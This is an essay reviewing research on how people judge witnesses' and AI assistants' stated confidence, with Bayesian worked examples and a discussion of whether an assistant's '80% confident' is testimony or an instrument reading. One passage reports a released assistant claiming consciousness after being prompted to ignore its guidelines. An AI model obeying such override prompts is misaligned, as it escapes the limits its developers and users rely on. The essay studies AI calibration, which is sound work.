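*Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which college students judged witnesses' credibility. In the second, according to the British Psychological Society, 103 participants compared a confident witness and a somewhat uncertain one, who gave conflicting testimony about a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible. Participants learned of this one error by each witness, but never learned who was right about the accident.

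Tenney and colleagues conclude that people infer how well calibrated a source is. A single mistake can justify the students' change of mind, even though it can't establish much about calibration, since a calibrated witness who is always 95% confident will be wrong one time in twenty. Suppose a listener thinks each witness is 80% likely to be calibrated, and otherwise is a bluffer who is right half the time however confident he sounds. One witness is 95% confident in everything he says and the other is 70% confident. Before learning of any mistake, the listener should give the confident witness's next statement a probability of 0.86 and the other's 0.66. A bluffer is ten times as likely to make a mistake as a calibrated witness who is 95% confident, but only 1.7 times as likely as one who is 70% confident. After one mistake each, the probabilities fall to 0.63 for the confident witness and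 0.64 for the other.

The reversal is therefore reasonable with these numbers, provided that a mistake about the morning is evidence about a witness's reliability on the accident. It would be an overreaction if the uncertain witness had been only 60% confident, because the listener should then end at 0.63 for the confident witness and 0.58 for the uncertain one.

In later work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choices. The researchers think people treat confidence as a valid cue until they get evidence of how it relates to accuracy, and then rely on that evidence. They add that credibility depends on whether sources were justified in believing what they did. That sounds more like judging whether confidence matched the evidence than whether it matched the outcome.

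In four experiments, *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* compared how adults and five- and six-year-old children judge an informant's credibility. Both groups used the informant's confidence and accuracy, but only the adults marked down informants whose confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

### Two forecasts of "likely"

People also respond to agreement between advisers, and their response depends on whether the advisers use numbers or words. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight studies with 7,334 participants. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022) describes their results for hypothetical stocks. When two advisers each gave a probability of 60% to 69% that the stocks would rise, most participants chose the same range. When both advisers called a rise "rather likely", many participants thought it was "quite likely" or even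 "very likely". Likewise, two forecasts of 30% to 39% left people at 30% to 39%, while two of "rather unlikely" moved them towards "quite unlikely".

Either response can be correct, depending on whether the advisers share their evidence. If two analysts each say 65% after reading the same company report, a listener who began at even odds should be at 0.65. If their evidence is independent, upco gives about 0.78. The participants who heard numbers responded as though the advisers shared their evidence, and many of those who heard words responded as though they didn't. But an adviser's choice of "rather likely" over "65%" doesn't indicate where his opinion came from.

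Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* reports that participants probably did not think an additional verbal forecast gave them more new information. This counts against defending the participants on the grounds that two analysts who quote figures probably used the same model, while two who use words have each thought it over. Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several other explanations and found no strong evidence for any of them. The size of the effect is also hard to judge from the phrases alone, because "rather likely" and "quite likely" may mean nearly the same probability to some people.

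Strueder and Windschitl summarise past research with a related finding: people who combined numerical forecasts were often insensitive to how independent their advisers were. This is harder to excuse, because a listener who knows whether two advisers share their evidence should take that into account when they agree, although one who has no idea can reasonably guess.

### What users infer from an AI's answer

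Small differences in an AI's wording can change how people respond. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on the phrase that introduced it. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". It was 68% for "I would answer it's", which contains no word for confidence. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so some of the differences between similar phrases may be noise.

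Many AI answers don't state confidence in words or numbers, so users have to infer it from the explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia. Participants never saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities, and got no feedback on which answers were right.

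In the first experiment, 122 participants read ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 read explanations that the researchers had prompted the model to write as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers then selected cases where the wording matched the model's token probability, to see how users would do if models expressed their confidence accurately. The table gives calibration error in percentage points and AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance.

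| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's token probabilities | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Users, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Users, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Model's token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Users, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Users, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

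Users given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

The study's design may explain part of that overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included unusually many hard ones. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions but only 63% of those the participants saw. Someone who correctly expected about 85% accuracy on the larger sample would therefore have been overconfident in the experiment. The choice of questions doesn't explain the overestimate for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both sets, or why users were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

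The reported gains from matched wording are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. But for GPT-3.5, the average result across all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result for ordinary explanations.

Users also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

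In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they gave the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their judgements about the model but did not make their own answers more accurate, because they knew too little to find the right answer even when they could tell that the model's was doubtful. Someone who can look things up is in a better position to find it.

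### Hedges that carry no information

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. All but a control group of 114 also saw answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. The search engine got four of the eight questions right. Some participants saw half of the answers begin with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and others saw half begin with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest. Participants got no feedback between questions and learned only at the end that some of the answers might have been inaccurate.

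| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The people in the last row never saw the AI's answers, so 58.4% is how often they reached the same answer on their own. Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference.

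Even random hedges made people more accurate. They could do this because the search engine was wrong half the time and participants could check its answers elsewhere, so almost any reason for caution was useful. Without AI answers, 93% of participants searched the internet, compared with only 19% with unhedged AI answers.

Random hedges could make people less accurate if the AI system were more accurate. In an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw impersonal hedges did about 15 points better on hedged answers than on unhedged ones when the AI was wrong, and about 12 points worse when it was right. If those effects stayed the same as the system's accuracy changed, such hedges would improve people's accuracy only while the system was right less than about 57% of the time.

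### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

Participants can do much better when they see outcomes. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested 200 people on 50 trials each. Each trial showed a one-second animation of coloured dots, then the colour an AI had judged most numerous and how confident it was. Participants decided whether the AI was correct and immediately found out if they were right. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time in every condition.

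| The AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Shifted upwards (overconfident) | 55% | 87% |
| Shifted downwards (underconfident) | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

In less than ten minutes, participants learned from experience to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence about as well as they learned to use the standard figures.

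Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that turns the AI's stated confidence *c* into the participant's probability *v* that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the stated confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 adopts every figure as it stands. After each outcome, both values shift in proportion to how far *v* was from the truth. (Upco has the same form, with *w* = 1 and the listener's own log odds as *b*.)

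On average, participants seem to have started with *b* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69, though individuals varied a good deal. A person with those values would read the AI's "80%" as 83%, "50%" as 65%, and "20%" as 41%. So participants initially took the AI nearly at its word when it was confident, but trusted it more than its own figures warranted when it wasn't.

The reversed condition was much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of its participants were still no more than 60% accurate, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions. These people had mostly stopped using the AI's confidence instead of learning to reverse it. They had strong evidence for reversing it, since only about one in 40 of the answers with confidence above 50% was right. However, each correct judgement earned only a cent, so some may not have been trying very hard.

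The experiment made learning easier than it would be with a real assistant. Even in the standard condition, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and answers marked "60%" were right about 96% of the time. Participants only had to learn what level of confidence divided right answers from wrong ones. It is harder to learn whether answers marked "80%" are right 80% or 65% of the time, and few users of a real assistant find out immediately whether an answer was true.

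Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens with and without that information. They varied an AI adviser's accuracy, not its stated confidence. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Over the first four discussions, the model was always right, right half the time, or always wrong.

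When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they followed a previously helpful model 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive in that case. Participants could hardly have spotted the bad advice on their own, since a separate group of students got only 47% of these questions right. People who know a subject better may not need feedback. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people adapted to an adviser's quality without it, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own.

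Participants tended to rely heavily on the models at the start and to rely on them less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, which also gave feedback, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the confidence an AI displays. Overconfident people therefore become better calibrated if the AI is less confident than they are, but worse calibrated if it is more confident. Some movement is reasonable, because an AI's low confidence may mean that the question is hard for everyone. But this movement can also lead people to count the AI's opinion twice. Suppose a user is 60% confident that a railway ran, and an assistant with independent evidence says 90%. Multiplying the odds takes her to 93%. If she first raises her own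 figure to 75% because of the assistant's answer and then multiplies, she ends at 96%.

### Mistakes and reasonable defaults

A high level of trust doesn't by itself violate Bayes' rule, because the right level depends on what the listener had reason to expect. Participants in several of these experiments got advice from systems that were wrong half the time or always, and anyone used to ordinary assistants would have expected better. Suppose someone expects an adviser to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get eight out of ten answers right. After four wrong answers in a row, her credence that the next answer is right should be 8/14, or about 0.57. If she has no view of her own, she can reasonably follow the adviser once more. If nobody tells her that the four answers were wrong, she has no reason to lower her trust.

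The same defence applies to the people who took random hedges seriously, since they had no way to know the hedges were random. It may even apply to the preference for long explanations, if people who explain themselves at length usually know more. Listeners would then be reasoning correctly from the false assumption that the same is true of language models, which can write a long explanation for any answer.

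The defence doesn't work for participants who saw 50 outcomes and still couldn't use a reversed signal, unless they weren't paying attention, or for people who ignore what they know about whether their advisers are independent. Responding differently to verbal and numerical forecasts also looks like a mistake, because it would make sense only if a second "likely" added more new information than a second "65%", and the participants apparently didn't think it did.

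Another default is to adopt an AI's stated confidence without having seen its record, which at present tends to make people too confident. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, though they are underconfident on the easiest tasks. A user who knows only this has reason to lower most of the figures she reads, but not all by the same amount.

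## What warrant a user gains from an AI's "80% confident"

Most users have to respond to an assistant's stated confidence without having seen how accurate its past reports were. How far they may rely on it depends partly on what kind of source an assistant is. An assistant's "80%" has something in common with both a person's testimony and an instrument's reading. A neighbour who tells the user he is 80% sure the railway ran gives her his word, while a barometer pointing to "Rain" gives her a reading without anyone having told her anything.

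### Someone's word or a reading

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell us things, from mere sources of information, which we can learn things from. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella 2025) uses a thermometer as an example of a mere source. We check whether a thermometer is calibrated, but we don't wonder whether it is sincere, argue with it or expect it to take anything back.

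Petruzella argues that people ordinarily treat conversational AI as an informant. They object to answers that look wrong, accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction, and get frustrated by evasive answers. Developers design assistants in ways that invite this, so a user who wants to treat the answers as mere data has to resist the design. This evidence is informal, and how people behave doesn't settle what they are entitled to believe. Petruzella replies that anyone who relies on the answers has already granted them the status of testimony. That doesn't seem to follow, because a pilot relies on an altimeter without treating its readings as testimony.

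The main reason to treat an AI's answers as instrument readings is that the AI doesn't take responsibility for them. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), summarizing a paper by Billy Wheeler on robots, notes that we can blame a person who tells us something false, but we don't, strictly speaking, blame an instrument. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the products of human testimony but lacks the standing of a testifier, because it doesn't assume responsibility as a speaker.

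On the assurance view, as Nickel describes it in *Assurance views of testimony*, a speaker who tells us something takes responsibility for its truth, and this act gives us a warrant of a different kind from evidence. One sign of this is that listeners can refer anyone who challenges the belief to the speaker.

With an AI assistant, it isn't clear who would be responsible for defending the claim. The user can ask the assistant to justify its 80%, but the reasons it gives may have played no part in producing the number. The company that built it may take responsibility for the product, but nobody there has considered this railway.

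Nickel also describes a case that shows what a listener can lose without an assurance. A device that reads brain waves shows Henrik that Serena believes some leftovers are still edible. He may not be able to conclude that they are, because her standards may be lower than his. If she had told him they were edible, she could have adjusted her claim to his standards. Reports of credence largely avoid this problem. If the device showed that Serena was 80% confident, Henrik could decide for himself whether 80% was enough. But they may still mean different things by "edible", just as a user and an assistant may differ over whether a goods train with one passenger carriage counts as a passenger service.

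Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", because neither theories of testimony nor theories of instruments fit. Theories of testimony assume a human testifier, while theories of instruments deal with signs such as the needle of a fuel gauge and pay little attention to the content of sentences. The new category recognises that the source isn't human but still lets us examine the content. The content matters because a fuel gauge reports on only one tank, whereas an assistant answers questions on many subjects. Its "80%" might be accurate for questions about railways in large cities but far too high for questions about those in tiny towns.

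The user's warrant may also depend on how she responds to the report. According to *Social Knowledge and Social Norms*, a belief based on testimony requires, among other things, that the listener takes herself to understand someone telling her something and defers to that speaker's authority. On these two points, a user who simply adopts the assistant's 80% is treating it as testimony. If she instead looks up the assistant's record and changes the number to 65%, she is treating it as an instrument reading.

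### Whether default trust extends to an assistant

If an assistant is an informant, anti-reductionists might allow a user to trust it until she has a reason not to. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists evidence for this default among people: most testimony is true, liars risk their reputations, parents and schools teach honesty, and speakers rarely have a motive to deceive. Listeners can also reject wildly implausible claims.

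That last safeguard works less well for language models. A stranger who is confused about local history may well say something odd, but a language model learns to write what usually comes next in a text, so its mistakes tend to look plausible. If it gets a railway's closing date wrong, the date it gives will probably still be a believable one.

It is harder to say whether an AI has anything that plays the role social norms play in human testimony. *Testimony, Trust, and Social Norms* (Graham 2012) describes what Paul Faulkner calls the testimony game, in which the listener wants the truth while the speaker wants to influence the listener. The problem is to explain why speakers don't exploit this. According to a review of Faulkner's book *Knowledge on Trust* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he gives most weight to internalised norms, which people follow because they think they ought to,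 whether or not it serves their other aims. *Assertions, Handicaps, and Social Norms* (2020) argues that norms keep assertions reliable by acting as deterrents.

Training could help make an AI's confidence reports accurate. If developers use a proper scoring rule, every inaccurate number lowers the model's reward, whereas a person who exaggerates her confidence often gets away with it. The habits that training produces also last after the rewards stop, so its effects resemble those of internalisation. *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms* (Graham 2019) argues that assertion persists through feedback. Listeners go on believing speakers because they benefit from true information, and speakers go on making assertions because listeners believe them. Training is also a kind of feedback, but if developers reward the answers people like best, it will favour whatever level of confidence people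 like best.

Evaluation and legal liability affect the model only indirectly, by giving a developer that fears embarrassment or a lawsuit a reason to retrain an overconfident assistant. However, stated confidence is hard to check. One closure notice can disprove a flat claim that a railway was running, but it doesn't show that "80%" was the wrong figure, because a calibrated source is wrong about a fifth of the time when it says "80%". Someone would need to collect many such answers to show that the assistant was overconfident, so a user who lost money by relying on one of them would struggle to prove that the figure was too high.

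The same difficulty protects people who overstate their confidence. Bruner argues in *Assertions deterrent or handicap* that even for flat assertions, deterrence often fails to make a person's assertions strong evidence of her beliefs.

According to Nickel, accountability makes a speaker more reliable, because she takes more care when she knows that others may ask her to justify a claim, and a listener who understands this has an extra reason to believe her. To reason this way about an assistant, a user would need grounds for thinking that the developer's care extends to railways in small towns. If she looked for those grounds, she would be doing what reductionists recommend.

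An anti-reductionist could reply that people don't need evidence that social norms work before they trust one another, so long as the norms do work. Likewise, a user might be entitled to trust an assistant if training has made its numbers accurate, even if she can't show that it has. But default trust gives way when a listener has special reasons to object, and current models' overconfidence on average is such a reason, so a user who knows about it can no longer rely on the default. A user who doesn't know may be blameless in adopting 0.8, but training will often not have made the numbers accurate, as the entitlement requires.

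The reductionist alternative doesn't require us to decide whether the assistant is an informant. Freiman discusses Ernest Sosa's account, on which we may trust our senses by default but need a rational basis for trusting an instrument. We get that basis by induction, as we use the instrument and find that it is right. Sosa treats language as an instrument that gives us access to other people's minds, so on his account knowledge from testimony presupposes knowledge from instruments. Freiman objects that Sosa doesn't explain how we get the indications that an instrument is reliable. The user faces the same difficulty in practice, since she asked the assistant because she didn't know the answer.

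### A source with no process for judging claims

A broader objection is that no track record could make an assistant's confidence worth trusting in the way a person's is. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which the model repeatedly picks a likely next word. They argue that nothing in this process separates true continuations from false ones. People can notice conflicting evidence, doubt themselves and withhold judgement, but a language model has to produce text. According to the paper, when a model writes "I'm not sure", the phrase is only a linguistic construction and does not signal internal uncertainty.

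"Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence" uses the term "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that a user feels she knows something without having judged it. The paper argues that the problem persists even when answers are accurate and calibrated, because it comes from how the answers are produced.

At least some models now appear to have an internal signal of uncertainty. The experiments described earlier linked stated confidence to information in models' activations, and GPT-4o's abstentions to its token probabilities. These results show that a model's expressions of uncertainty can depend on more than how a sentence is usually worded, though they don't show that a model evaluates claims as a person does.

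Even if the objection is right about the process, a user could still gain warrant from the result. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a reliabilist view, on which an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth or having intentions, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. A barometer has no process for evaluating claims about the weather, but it would be odd to ignore it for that reason. The user needs an answer with a likelihood ratio other than 1.

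Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger case about fluency. If a model writes equally well whether it is right or wrong, the quality of its prose has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the user's confidence in the answer. The model's stated confidence may have a different ratio, which she can find only by checking such reports against whether the answers were right.

Their objection also points to a limit on relying on a record. A barometer in a pressurised aircraft cabin still gives a reading, but the reading has little to do with the weather outside. A person who understood barometers would know not to use it there. If an assistant can't similarly tell when its own confidence stops being informative, the user has to notice for herself that her question is unlike the ones in the record. People also miss the limits of their own expertise, so the difference is one of degree,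 but it gives her a reason to be cautious about unusual questions even when the record is good.

### Whose confidence it is

"I'm 80% confident" is partly a statement about the speaker, so a user might also ask whether it is good evidence about the assistant. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions for taking a model's statements about itself as evidence for what they report. "I" must refer to the system that produces the statement (the reference condition), and the reported state must help produce the statement (the causation condition).

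Šekrst studied AI statements about consciousness rather than confidence, tracing them through the training of small models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. One released assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers when she asked it plainly, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when she prompted it to ignore its guidelines. The phrase "as an AI language model" was nearly absent from the general text used in the early stages of training, but common in the example dialogues that developers chose for later stages. She concludes that such denials and claims are equally poor evidence about what goes on inside the model. She doesn't extend her measurements to larger systems.

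A model that has only learned to continue text can easily fail the reference condition. When continuing a post from a railway forum, it might write "I'm 80% confident" because forum members write such things, and the 80% would then describe an imaginary member's confidence. Šekrst leaves open the possibility that "I" does refer to the system in a finished assistant.

In an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Ted Mark proposes that language models can give indirect reports of what some authority would say. A user is justified in believing such a report if, among other things, she justifiably believes that the model reports the authority reliably. On this reading, the 80% would be the authority's confidence, and the user would have to allow for errors in reporting it. Suppose the authority's "80%" claims are true 80% of the time, the model reports the authority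 correctly 90% of the time, and when it misreports, the claim is true half the time. The user should then be 77% confident in the claim.

For the causation condition, Šekrst asks whether the statement would have changed if the state had been different but the prompt the same. Stated confidence does better on this test than claims about consciousness, because researchers have altered models' activations to trace how the numbers arise. But she also requires researchers to identify the state by something other than its tendency to produce such statements. In a convincing experiment, researchers would find a state that predicts whether answers are right, change it while keeping the prompt fixed, and check whether the stated number changes as expected. Even then, more than one state might affect the number, and Kumaran's finding suggests that readiness to commit is one of them.

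Šekrst also requires a statement about an inner state to stay the same when only the framing changes. Stated confidence often fails this requirement, since models reported higher confidence in the same answer when it appeared to be their own. A shift of a few points is less damaging than a change from denial to assertion, but it means part of the number comes from the framing.

None of this determines what the user should think about the railway. A program with no internal state resembling confidence could look up how often its past answers on each topic were right and print "I'm 80% confident" when the rate was 80%. As a report about an inner state, the sentence would fail the causation condition, yet it could be perfectly calibrated. Another system might meet both conditions and report a real internal state accurately, but if that state were unrelated to whether its answers were true, the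 number would be useless to her.

Šekrst compares a statement that fails the causation condition to a tape recording of someone saying that it is raining, which gives no information about today's weather. But a recording can be good evidence about something that doesn't change. Whether a railway ran in 1950 is fixed, and that fact could have shaped the assistant's answer through timetables, local histories and the web pages the model was trained on. The stated confidence needs its own connection to whether the answer is true. If the assistant added "I'm 80% confident" to every answer, true or false, those words wouldn't help a listener decide which answers to believe.

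An AI's reports of confidence are also easier to check than its reports of consciousness. Petruzella describes a "credibility trap" in which what a system says about its inner states may only reflect how developers trained it to talk about them. This applies to a model trained to say "80%" as well, but a user can score that number by looking up whether the railway ran, while she has no comparable way to check a claim to be conscious.

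### Three users who hear the same answer

Suppose Lena, Omar and Ruth each ask the assistant whether the town had a passenger railway, and each gets the answer "Yes, I'm 80% confident." Half of all similar towns had one, and none of the three has any other evidence. Lena knows nothing about the assistant's record. Omar has read the calibration figures its developer published. Ruth has kept a log of its past answers about railways in small towns.

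**Lena** thinks it equally likely that the assistant's "80%" is worth 80%, meaning that such answers are true 80% of the time, and that it is worth nothing, which would leave her at 0.5. If hearing the answer doesn't change that split, her credence should be

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

Hearing the answer leaves the probability that the assistant is good unchanged only if a good assistant and a worthless one were equally likely to give it. Suppose Lena thinks a good assistant would answer one question in ten with "Yes, I'm 80% confident", while a worthless one would answer three in ten that way. Hearing it then lowers the probability that her assistant is good from a half to a quarter, and her credence that the answer is yes should be 0.575.

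The even split needs some support too. If Lena chose it only because she had no idea what to think, her 0.65 follows correctly from her starting point, but someone equally ignorant could have started at one-quarter or three-quarters and ended at 0.575 or 0.725. General knowledge can help her choose, such as knowing that many people find assistants useful for such questions or that models tend to be overconfident. An anti-reductionist who extends default trust to the assistant would put her at 0.8, 15 points higher than the even split does.

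Lena can reasonably think the railway probably ran, but she shouldn't believe outright that it did, and she should be ready to change her mind. If she checks one other answer marked "80%", her credence rises to about 0.68 if that answer is right and falls to about 0.59 if it is wrong. She would lose most of her reason for moving above 0.5 if she found that the assistant gives 80% to almost everything, or that it answers "No, I'm 80% confident" when she asks again.

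Omar has read that 80% of the answers marked "80%" in the developer's tests were correct. This is ordinary testimony. The developer has made an unhedged claim about a test result, other people can repeat the test, and the developer will look bad if they get a different result. The claim is therefore subject to the norms and sanctions that were hard to identify for the assistant's own "80%".

However, the older Stanford entry gives self-serving assertions as an example of those a listener has special reason to doubt, and a company that sells an assistant gains from good figures. The company could mislead Omar without lying, by publishing only the best of several test results or figures only for the models that did well.

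Nickel's discussion of Diederik Stapel shows that a good reputation doesn't guarantee reliable testimony. Stapel was a Dutch social psychologist and dean whose colleagues trusted his data, much of which turned out to be fraudulent. He was well trained, journals had vetted his work, and he had a reputation to defend. Nickel suggests that where standards are high, as in science, people are warranted in relying on testimony only if there are substantial independent checks. Marchal and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, likewise want trust in AI systems to rest on properties that people can verify.

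Even if the published figures are true, they may be about something other than the answer Omar received. He needs to know several things about the test:

- whether its questions were like his, since a test of school science says little about local history;
- whether it used the percentages that the assistant writes or its token probabilities, which users don't see;
- whether the assistant was judging its own answers in an ordinary conversation, and how the testers worded the request;
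- whether the version they tested is the one he is using.

An update doesn't automatically make the assistant untrustworthy. Edward Hinchman points out in *Can Trust itself ground a Reason?* that a clock can be reliable as soon as someone has repaired it, before it has run properly for a while. That explains when a source is trustworthy, but Omar also needs a reason to believe that it is. Someone who opens the back of a clock can see that the repair is sound. Omar can't inspect the assistant this way, and the update may have improved its answers while making its confidence less accurate.

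Suppose Omar, like Lena, starts out thinking that the assistant's "80%" is equally likely to be accurate or worthless on questions like his. He thinks there was a 90% chance that the developer would publish such figures if "80%" was accurate on these questions, and a 60% chance if it was worthless, because the test may have covered other subjects and the company may have chosen a flattering test. The figures then raise the chance that "80%" is accurate for his question from 50% to 60%, and his credence in the railway should be 0.68, only slightly above Lena's. If an independent group had published the same result for small-town history and ordinary conversations, he might lower the 60% chance of publication to 10%, and his credence should then be 0.77.

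So if Omar has no particular reason to suspect the company, he may believe that the assistant did well on the developer's test while being much less sure that its 80% is right for this railway. A failed attempt to repeat the test would undermine both beliefs. If he learned that the test included no history or used an older version of the assistant, he would lose most of his reason for ending up more confident than Lena, even though the published figures could still be true.

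**Ruth** has logged 40 of the assistant's "80%" answers about railways in small towns, and 26 were true. With the uniform starting point used earlier for track records, her credence should be about 0.64. This is almost the same as Lena's but much more stable. Ruth's next logged answer would move her only to 0.65 if it is right, or to 0.63 if it is wrong.

Ruth has the inductive basis that Sosa requires for instruments, and she doesn't need to know whether the assistant has beliefs, means what it writes or reports a state of its own. But she still relies partly on testimony, because she checked the answers against timetables and local histories that other people wrote. A reductionist who insisted that her reasons rest on no testimony would have to reject her log, along with almost every other record of answers about history.

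Her checks might also not be independent of the assistant. Suppose she confirmed six of the 26 answers only on a website the model probably learned from. If the website was wrong all six times, the true rate was 20 out of 40, and the assistant's "80%" gave her no evidence on a question with even odds. The log could also be biased by what she chose to include. If she looked up only the answers that surprised her, it probably contains too many mistakes and makes the assistant look worse than it is.

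If Ruth also reads the developer's figures, she can use them as a starting point. If she gave them the weight of ten answers, eight of them true, her estimate would be 0.68. She has little reason to give them much more weight, because her log covers the subject she is asking about and she knows how she worded the questions. But if the assistant were replaced by a new version, her log would describe the old one, and Ruth might learn more from the developer's figures than from her own if the developer had tested the new version.
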